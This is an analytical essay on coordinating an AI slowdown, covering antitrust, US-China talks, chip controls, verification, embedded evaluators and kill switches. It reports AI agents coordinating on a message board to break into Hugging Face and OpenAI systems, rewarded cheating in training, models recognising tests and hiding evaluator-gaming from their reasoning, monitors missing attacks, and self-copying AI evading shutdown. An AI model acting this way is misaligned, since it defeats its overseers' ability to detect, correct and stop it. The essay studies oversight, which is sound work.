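Two companies in the 10% game could in principle sign a contract that fined whichever one raced. The main obstacle is antitrust law, which may treat a joint slowdown as an unlawful agreement between competitors. Arguing that the agreement improves safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

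In June 2026 Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent such a pause. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from much milder cooperation, such as testing models together or sharing safety information, even when it clearly benefits the public.

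Sacks is right that nobody needs permission to slow down. A company can do so alone, or ask Congress for a law that binds all companies, as Amodei did in November. But in the 10% game, a company that slows down alone gets the worst result available, so that freedom is of little use. In the 15% game, the companies might be able to slow down together without a contract if each announced its own limits and let outside evaluators confirm them. This still carries some legal risk, because courts can sometimes infer an agreement from public signals followed by matching behaviour.

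Amodei also relies on a gentler mechanism, which he calls the Race to the Top. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company, but it is plausible for practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing risk assessments. A long delay is different because it means giving up the lead, and he concedes that the mechanism works best for the company in front.

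### Companies that follow

Even if the leading developers agreed to slow down, smaller ones could keep going, and they would close the gap and win customers while the leaders waited. If a developer that publishes its weights reached a dangerous capability, anyone with enough chips would have it too.

Developers that are behind also copy better models through distillation, which means training their own model on the better one's outputs. Days before Amodei's September essay, three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and said many AI companies use the technique.

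How much followers gain from a slowdown depends partly on how much of their progress comes from copying. A developer that mostly copies will catch up quickly and then slow down because it has nothing better to copy, while one that does its own research can overtake the leaders. The leaders have some influence over how much followers can copy. If they delay training but keep selling their best models, followers can go on distilling them, whereas a delay in release leaves followers with older models to learn from.

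### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Trump thinks the prize is enormous and the danger is a hoax, and in the game both beliefs make racing more attractive. If the prize were 20 instead of 10, a rival would pace only if being the only one to race brought a danger above 22%, which is more than the danger when both race.

In September, Trump refused to slow AI development. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", in a post quoted in WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson also opposed a moratorium, because he thought China would overtake the United States. He wanted technology companies to take the lead in making AI safer.

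The Chinese government did not say whether it would slow down. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI, and called for the technology's "open and inclusive development". The state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". Beijing still appears to see some danger in AI, since the head of its Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

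Ten days later, on 24 September, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump still said he was reluctant to add guardrails. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

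The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if agents like those in the July attack broke into Chinese infrastructure. Washington would need a way to convince Beijing that it hadn't ordered the attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche raised this case in an article quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The investor Stephen Wu told the news agency AFP that the real questions were whether the text defined an "incident" and who would staff each end of the channel.

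After a further meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, because superintelligence "may be too super". He did not say what the guardrails would cover or when negotiations would start, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026).

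None of this limits how fast either country develops AI, and Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, considers an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chan also thinks Trump can allow talks more easily because he is confident in the American lead. Exchanging testing methods may do more for a slowdown than anything else the two governments have discussed, because it could change what each believes about the danger. Trump's language changed considerably in ten weeks, though he may mean very little by it.

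### Slowing China by restricting chips

The United States already tries to slow Chinese developers without their consent. It controls exports of advanced chips, and the best one Chinese companies can buy with a licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* credits these controls, along with American and allied innovation, for the democracies' substantial lead in compute. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it competes with the companies the controls hold back.

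Chinese developers could get round the controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. A rule that took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips abroad.

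This is useful evidence that restricting compute slows a developer, since Moonshot knows its own plans better than outsiders do. If each release brought the same improvement as before, doubling the gap between releases would halve Moonshot's rate of progress. But the forecast reached the public second-hand, and Moonshot has reason to describe a rule that hurts it as harmful. It might also put more improvement into each release, find more efficient algorithms or move to Chinese chips. Even if the gap did double, it would be unclear how much of the delay came from the chip restrictions, because American companies are also trying to stop distillation.

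If the forecast proved right for all Chinese developers, American companies could also halve their speed and keep the same lead in capability. That is roughly how Amodei hopes to combine pacing with staying ahead. But he also wants China's cooperation, and Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing would naturally ask what cooperation on safety could look like while Washington restricted China's access to compute. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the November rule, and Xi's government was trying to stop further controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for limits it could verify, but Amodei wants it to keep the controls during negotiations.

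The controls may also become less effective. Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump similarly said that if America doesn't sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves".

### How inspectors could check a limit

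Any joint limit needs a way to catch cheating, and most proposals start with chips. Barnett describes a system in which governments move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and make sure new chips go only there. A handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, so tracking new ones should be fairly easy. Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find, especially smuggled ones, which leave no ordinary sales records. Future chips could contain a device that reports their location, and could be designed to stop working if someone disables it.

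Barnett also recommends that small buyers rent computing power instead of owning chips, because rented chips stay in a few large data centres that inspectors can find. The November rule works against this. A Chinese developer that can't rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia, for example, has more reason to use Chinese chips at home, where American inspectors would be less likely to see them. Restricting a rival's computing power can therefore make it harder to track.

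In the monitored data centres, inspectors would have to distinguish permitted work from forbidden training. Patterns in power use and memory traffic give some clues, but nobody has built a system that could withstand tampering by a government. As a last resort, countries could switch the chips off. Rivals could verify this much more easily, but it would also end ordinary use of those chips.

A limit on compute weakens as algorithms improve, so some proposals also restrict research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 mechanisms that could help to enforce such restrictions. Five of them are ways of preventing violations more than checking for them. The table groups them by target:

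| Target | Number | Examples | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, spying, interviews, international search warrants | Whistleblowing, spying and interviews are ready; reliable lie detection is not |
| Known AI organisations | 12 | Signed staff statements, resident auditors, AI review of code | Staff statements are easy; outsiders can't yet be sure that automated reviews are complete and honest |
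| Known chips | 5 | Checks on training methods and on what people ask models to do | These need the most research |
| Spread of dangerous models and methods | 3 | Better security for weights and algorithms | Companies can start now, but probably couldn't stop a determined state |

Several of the ready mechanisms have precedents. An American programme for reporting financial crime gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards for exposing secret AI projects, with asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member country demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. No country has used this power, which suggests that the political obstacles to an inspection can be greater than the legal ones.

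Each detection method can be imperfect if several are used together. If four methods each had a 30% chance of catching a secret project in a given year, and they worked independently, at least one would catch it about 76% of the time. In practice they wouldn't be fully independent, because a government that is good at hiding from spies is probably also good at preparing its researchers for interviews. Scher also warns that governments could use the more intrusive methods against political opponents or legitimate research.

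### Research in secret

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep twice that many chips unmonitored. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster as small as eight chips.

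Small experiments are often misleading, however, and researchers usually have to test a promising idea on many more chips before they can rely on it. Someone who made a discovery in secret would want to use it in a large training run, and the large clusters would be monitored. Scher therefore highly values reviewing those runs' code for undeclared methods. This wouldn't detect the secret research, but it would stop cheats from using the results on the largest clusters.

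A ban would also discourage most people from attempting frontier research. Scher informally guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If better algorithms now cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, and progress is proportional to effort, then a tenth of the effort would reduce the compute needed by only about 10% a year. A limit on compute would therefore stay effective for much longer.

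Both arguments weaken if AI does the research. At present, a secret project needs rare experts as well as chips, and spies can notice when experts disappear from public view. Once AI models can replace the experts, the project needs only chips and a copy of the models' weights. Monitoring these models raises fewer objections than monitoring human researchers, but inspectors can do it only if they know where the models are running.

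### The closing window

Barnett argues that governments should act now even if they don't yet want to slow AI, because they could lose the option of restraint before they decide whether to use it. Restraint is feasible while training a dangerous model takes thousands of chips in places that inspectors can find. But chips are spreading to more countries, training needs fewer of them as algorithms improve, and researchers are learning to train one model across many small clusters. If someone trains a dangerous model anyway, governments also have to control who runs it, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it.

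Barnett identifies 15 ways this could happen and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse, including progress in algorithms and the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Six more, such as the spread of chips and society's growing dependence on AI, would be difficult to reverse. The other four, such as governments' refusal to allow international verification, are reversible.

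How long the window will stay open is very uncertain. Suppose a training run now needs 10,000 chips, and no one can keep more than 16 unmonitored. If better algorithms cut the number of chips needed to a third each year, the same run would fit on 16 chips in just under six years. At the highest rate Barnett cites, a sixtyfold reduction each year, it would take about 19 months. Both estimates leave out improvements in chips and cover only models as capable as today's. If only far more capable models are dangerous, the window is longer, though automated research could shorten it again.

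The argument for early preparation is convincing because preparing unnecessarily does much less harm than failing to prepare. A government that tracks chips and never needs the information has wasted some money and annoyed some buyers, but a government that doesn't track them may be unable to recover the information later if it needs it. This argument supports tracking chips, developing monitoring methods and exchanging information with rivals. It supports limiting AI development now less strongly, because that would cost far more.

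The time when a slowdown is technically feasible may be running out, while governments may be growing more willing to agree to one. Trump's September refusal and his November announcement are weak evidence of that shift, but a serious incident could change governments' minds quickly. Barnett accepts that leaders are unlikely to agree to intrusive verification today but might later if they thought it was the only way to avoid a catastrophe. If the equipment for checking compliance with a limit isn't ready by then, their agreement could come too late to help.

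### The comparison with nuclear arms control

Supporters of a joint slowdown often cite nuclear treaties, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limits despite distrusting each other. Under the START treaties, they let each other's inspectors into nuclear sites. The treaties from SALT I to New START also allowed each side to monitor the other with satellites and similar means, and forbade interference with that monitoring. Distrust alone therefore does not rule out an agreement, but it is a reason to include inspections.

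In other respects the comparison is less encouraging. Missiles are easier to count than training runs, and a model, unlike a warhead, can be copied in an afternoon. A country can prove that it has destroyed a missile by cutting it up in front of inspectors, but it can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a model. Small violations also mattered less with nuclear weapons, because each side had thousands of warheads and ten hidden ones would have changed little. One hidden data centre could matter enormously if AI there was improving itself.

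SALT I froze the number of missile launchers in 1972 but did not limit the warheads on each missile, and both countries then added more warheads. A cap on compute alone would have the same weakness, because developers could still improve their algorithms. SALT I also took about two and a half years to negotiate, and the first START treaty took nine, while Amodei worries about what a swarm of agents could do within 6 to 12 months.

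The ban on biological weapons is a closer comparison in some ways, because laboratories are small and have many legitimate uses. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention, which had no inspections, and then secretly built a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected the programme existed but did not learn its scale until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. This history is a serious problem for MIRI's claim that a large secret AI project would be hard to hide, though AI projects also need chips that inspectors might trace. It supports Scher's emphasis on whistleblowers, but whistleblowers are a less dependable safeguard if AI does the research, because a secret project would then employ far fewer people who might defect.

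## What independent evaluators can verify

Companies could check on each other more easily than countries can, by letting outside evaluators work in their offices. Amodei calls this the key step towards verifying any promise to slow down. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei's September commitment, under which these evaluators would verify that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished model.

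### What someone inside can see

Evaluators test a finished model by giving it tasks and studying what it does. This can reveal a dangerous ability or a bad habit, but only in models that a company hands over and in situations that the evaluators thought of. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the July attack, so a check before release would have missed it.

An evaluator inside OpenAI could have noticed the agents' messages and the rewarded cheating during training, and objected in late June to letting the test continue. But OpenAI's own staff saw some of this, so an evaluator would have helped only if they recognised that it mattered and were free to say so.

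Outsiders can also find faults that a company has missed. In a trial from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI, and they found several weaknesses in the system that monitors its agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both researchers had an escort on site and that their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions.

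### The example of bank examiners

Amodei cites banking as a precedent. American regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks, where they read internal documents, question staff and can order a bank to change its practices. The known weakness is that examiners who spend years inside a bank can come to share its view of the risks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision. He found that its examiners deferred too much to the banks, and one supervisor described seeing this set in within three weeks. Regulators rotate examiners between banks partly for this reason.

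AI evaluators are close to AI companies from the start. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

Gyges also objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Unlike a bank examiner, METR can evaluate a company only if the company invites it. In a footnote to its report on the July attack, noted by The Indian Express, METR acknowledged that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies. That dependence gives an evaluator a reason to be agreeable, even if it has no friends at the company.

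### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came on 29 September, 17 days after Altman promised evaluators employee-like access to OpenAI. It asks companies for four layers of control, which Hindustan Times sets out:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
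3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives reports from both.

Six executives signed: Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Nadella attended but did not sign. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard points out that it doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which might later become law. Until then, a company could apparently satisfy the third layer by choosing its own evaluator and asking it a narrow question.

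### Who is inside by December 2026

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic (2025) also announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they examine, a standard that Accenture doesn't meet.

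METR has a stronger position. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

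Anthropic seems to have conceded some of this late. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two unnamed sources, that as recently as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. They feared evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

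OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table shows what each evaluator at the two companies examines, and the main limit on its work:

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Model design is off limits |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Needs approval to publish |
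| Faculty | Anthropic | Model behaviour and resistance to attack | More limited access and publication rights than METR |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; OpenAI pre-approves staff for interviews |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | One run; a broader study of monitoring is not yet agreed |
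| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Some of this work can't be done by testing a finished model. Apollo, for example, will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers. But the work falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's evaluators must also inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches them without pre-approval, which is likely to discourage anyone who wants to report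 a problem quietly.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. It can at least say when OpenAI has refused. OpenAI answered its critics by saying that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) was unimpressed, and objected that OpenAI gives each evaluator different terms. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.)

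### What deep access has produced so far

On 5 November METR published two assessments based on confidential Anthropic data, as part of a project that began before the embedding. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An evaluator with access to a company's confidential data can therefore still disagree with it publicly on an important question.

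The other assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

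He has a point, since a slowdown would be harder to maintain if the evaluators' reports taught everyone how to speed up. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and readers can't tell which purpose each one serves. They have to trust METR's judgement instead of the company's. That is an improvement if METR is independent, so its ties to the industry matter more.

### Six days at OpenAI

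The investigation of the July attack shows how much the terms of access can affect what outsiders learn. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but the company provided free use of the AI model that read the transcripts. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth.

OpenAI first invited Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt for two days, then asked them back twice, for six days in total. They began with about 285 transcripts OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third visit they received 1,196, which OpenAI had found with a simple search for agents that used the message board. Cotra told The New York Times, in an article carried by The Indian Express, that their view changed in big ways over the six days, and that they didn't learn how the agents had organised themselves until the last day. A report written after the first two days would probably have misled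 people.

OpenAI also limited the inquiry to seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could interview researchers, and spoke with nine in some depth, but they could not run the research model to see how it would behave under different instructions. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The company had the right to redact anything not public, and it removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions they mention.

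The volume of evidence was also a problem. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them all. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which Wijk called "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. Another developer's model that had no part in the attack might have been less likely to adopt the agents' point of view, but OpenAI would have had to show its transcripts to a competitor's system.

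Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent, but acknowledge being less sure of their findings than they would be about a simpler incident. Others were less happy with it. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood, where Greenblatt works, but he told The New York Times that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important one. He thought the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure probably mattered more. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises AI companies, pointed out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though the makers of those systems also care about their intellectual property.

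The report was worth having, although the critics are right about its scope. Its findings contradicted OpenAI's account of the agents' motives and of whether they had altered their records, even though OpenAI had the right to redact the report. It remains weak evidence about everything OpenAI left out, because a company that chooses the questions can avoid embarrassing answers without redacting anything.

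### What a thousand clean runs prove

Even an evaluator with perfect access can't show by testing alone that a failure is very rare. If an agent misbehaves in 0.3% of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 1,000 runs is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after 1,000 clean runs, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%, which still allows up to about 3,000 failures in a million runs.

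In general, the highest rate that a clean test leaves open is about 3 divided by the number of runs:

| Clean runs | Failure rate still possible | Failures that would mean in a million runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The result is much weaker if the agents communicate, because they are then not independent. Suppose the 1,000 agents work in ten groups of 100, and either all the agents in a group misbehave or none do. The test then amounts to ten runs, and even if all ten are clean, the failure rate could be as high as 26%. Real agents don't act in complete unison, but in July more than 90% of those active on the message board joined the attack, so it would be a serious mistake to count them as hundreds of separate tests.

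Embedded evaluators have an advantage because a company's everyday use of its models produces far more runs than any test. Suppose they could search the records of a million independent runs with a monitor that catches only one failure in ten. If they found no failures, the true rate would probably be below 30 in a million (0.003%), a limit a hundred times lower than the one from the test with 1,000 runs. But they would need to know what share of failures the monitor misses, which is hard to measure if agents are trying to avoid detection.

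### When a model suspects a test

The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. If a model recognises about half of its tests, as Astra did, and always behaves well in those, only about 500 of 1,000 clean runs are informative, and the limit doubles to 0.6%. If it recognises 99% of them, only ten are informative, and the limit rises to 26%. More tests of the same kind would help little if the model recognised nearly all of them.

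Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal the problem. Anthropic found cases in training where its Mythos model considered how an evaluator would score its work, with no sign of this in its written reasoning. At least one case involved deliberate concealment, according to AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. Anthropic also disclosed that the program assigning rewards accidentally had access to the written reasoning in about 8% of the model's reinforcement learning. A model trained that way might learn to write whatever reasoning scores well, though Anthropic was unsure how large the effect was. An outsider who only tested the finished model could not have discovered the mistake.

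A failed test is still good evidence of a problem, and an embedded evaluator can compare a model's conduct in tests with its conduct at work. But Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to conclude much from results beyond the specific settings of the test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. She writes that companies rarely make standardised safety claims that anyone could check, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control.

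### What a slowdown would need from evaluators

Cotra's warning applies more to claims that a model is safe than to claims that a company has slowed down. An evaluator who can see a computing cluster's schedule can confirm that a training run has not begun. Anthropic's 14-day rule is harder to check, because someone has to see what staff use the new model for and judge whether each job counts as safety research. Checking a cap on the compute used for capabilities research requires the same judgement across the whole company. A capability threshold is harder still to check, since it depends on tests that a model may recognise.

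Evaluators would therefore need access to computing records, internal models, training data and private conversations with staff. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews and timely publication, and disclose access limits and redactions. The evaluators would also need enough people. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Six people may be enough to confirm the date of a training run, but not to follow everything a frontier company does.

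Evaluators can get independent funding more easily than independent access. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, so it can work without AI companies' fees. But it still needs their permission, and a company that dislikes a report can decline to renew the arrangement. A law requiring companies to admit evaluators chosen by someone else would remove that threat. Regulators could also rotate evaluators between companies, as they do with bank examiners. AI companies might resist this because they fear that evaluators will take secrets to competitors. Reuters reported that the companies had discussed barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

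Evaluators can publish some of what they find, but none of the agreements described so far gives them the power to stop work. Publication may be enough to enforce a promise that a company cares about keeping, since investors and rivals would learn that the company had broken it. But publication would be too slow if agents were already breaking into another company's servers, or if a few weeks of forbidden training could win the race. Amodei's November proposals would give regulators the power to block training, and evaluators could then supply the evidence for an order. A private non-profit would be an odd body to hold that power, especially if it relied on the company's goodwill.

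A joint slowdown would also require each company to believe its rivals' evaluators. OpenAI, for example, would have to believe what METR said about Anthropic. METR's work at Anthropic includes assessing the company's safety practices, but Zvi points out that none of OpenAI's four evaluators is tasked with checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

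## Whether an advanced AI system can be switched off

Today, if an evaluator finds a dangerous agent at work, somebody can usually stop it at once. *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a Scientific American article by Hall, quotes Michael Vermeer of the research institute RAND, who thinks a local switch is technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." He thinks doing this worldwide would be almost impossible. Whether an AI system can be switched off therefore depends largely on what has to be stopped and whether the system might act to keep itself running.

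### What there is to stop

A kill switch can act on anything from one running program to a whole building. The speeds in this table are rough and don't include the time it takes somebody to decide to act.

| What stops | Who can stop it | How fast | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One process | Whoever runs the agent | Seconds | The unfinished work |
| One agent's access to accounts and tools | Whoever issued the login details | Minutes, or longer if several organisations issued them | Anything else that uses the same login |
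| A deployed model | The company that hosts it | Minutes | The service of every customer |
| Every copy of the weights | The developer, if no copy has left its machines; otherwise nobody | Unknown | A search of every machine that might hold a copy |
| A data centre | Its owner, or whoever controls its power | Minutes | Everything else that runs there |

Companies already sell smaller-scale kill switches. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, has a product that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a customer's whole account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. It also blocks the agent's login details, because the agent could otherwise continue from another process after the first is ended.

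Several people want to build the off switch for data centres into the chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid licence. Mark Nitzberg, who runs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each chip could stop unless it received a signal from the authorities every minute.

A switch that stops chips quickly will also stop them by mistake. If chips needed a signal every minute to keep running, and one signal in 100,000 went missing, a single chip would halt about five times a year. In a training run on 10,000 chips, at least one chip would miss its signal in roughly one minute out of ten. To prevent these interruptions, engineers would have to let chips run for a while without a signal, but a dangerous system could then keep running for just as long after the signal was cut off.

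### Systems in one place and in many

Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto explains in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?* that whoever deployed an agent can stop it by cutting off its computing power. This gets harder once the agent has acted outside its original environment. Papernot gives the example of an AI that spreads a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Defenders would have to stop the copies on each device, all at the same time.

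Defenders would have to remove every copy simultaneously because any survivors multiply. Suppose a worm has 10,000 copies and defenders remove 99.9% of them in a day. Ten remain, and if every copy makes one new copy a day, there are more than 10,000 again after ten days.

Hussein Abbass of the University of New South Wales divides AI systems into three levels of complexity. He considers an emergency shutdown possible, in theory and in practice, for a centralised system that its operator fully controls. At his other two levels, the AI has permission to act on other software, machines or whole systems, and stopping everything would be much harder. Thierry Poibeau of France's national research centre adds that nobody controls AI as a whole, so the image of a single button is misleading.

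Whether a system can be switched off also depends on where its weights are running. An agent may act on thousands of machines while every decision it makes comes from a model in one company's data centre. The company can then stop the decisions by stopping the model, although programs the agent has left on other machines may keep running. A frontier model can't run on an ordinary laptop because it needs several powerful chips. But if a copy of the weights reaches someone else's chips, the developer's own switch won't stop that copy.

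When a developer publishes a model's weights, it deliberately lets others copy them, and nobody can withdraw the copies. Governments could still restrict the large clusters that serve the model to many users, but a small group with its own chips could keep running it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open questions how far AI could spread before a national or international off switch became infeasible, and how to protect such a switch from hackers or from a misaligned AI that might use it against other systems.

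### Noticing in time

An off switch is useless until someone knows there is a reason to use it. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the simple case for an off switch assumes that people can identify the danger in time, trace it to parts they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. In July, OpenAI controlled the machines its agents ran on but took days to connect those agents with the attack on Hugging Face.

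Companies are now trying to shorten that delay with AI monitoring of other AI. OpenAI, which has a 30-minute rule for serious alerts, wants shutdowns to be fully automatic when a problem is severe. Axios reports on a test of Anthropic's monitoring, described in the company's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, that used 40 simulated attacks and ten trials. The monitor never caught 20 of the attacks and caught only eight every time. If each attack went through all ten trials, the monitor caught between 23% and 47% of attempts. METR then spent three weeks attacking the system and found weaknesses unknown to Anthropic, which has since patched some of them.

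Automatic shutdown also makes false alarms more disruptive. Suppose a company runs 10,000 jobs a day, one of them dangerous, and its monitor catches 90% of dangerous jobs but wrongly flags one harmless job in 1,000. It will stop about ten harmless jobs for each dangerous one. That is tolerable if a stopped job can resume an hour later. But if each alarm shut down a service customers relied on, staff would soon look for ways to make the monitor less sensitive.

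ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* warns that someone who spots a fault in another company's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act.

### The cost of switching off

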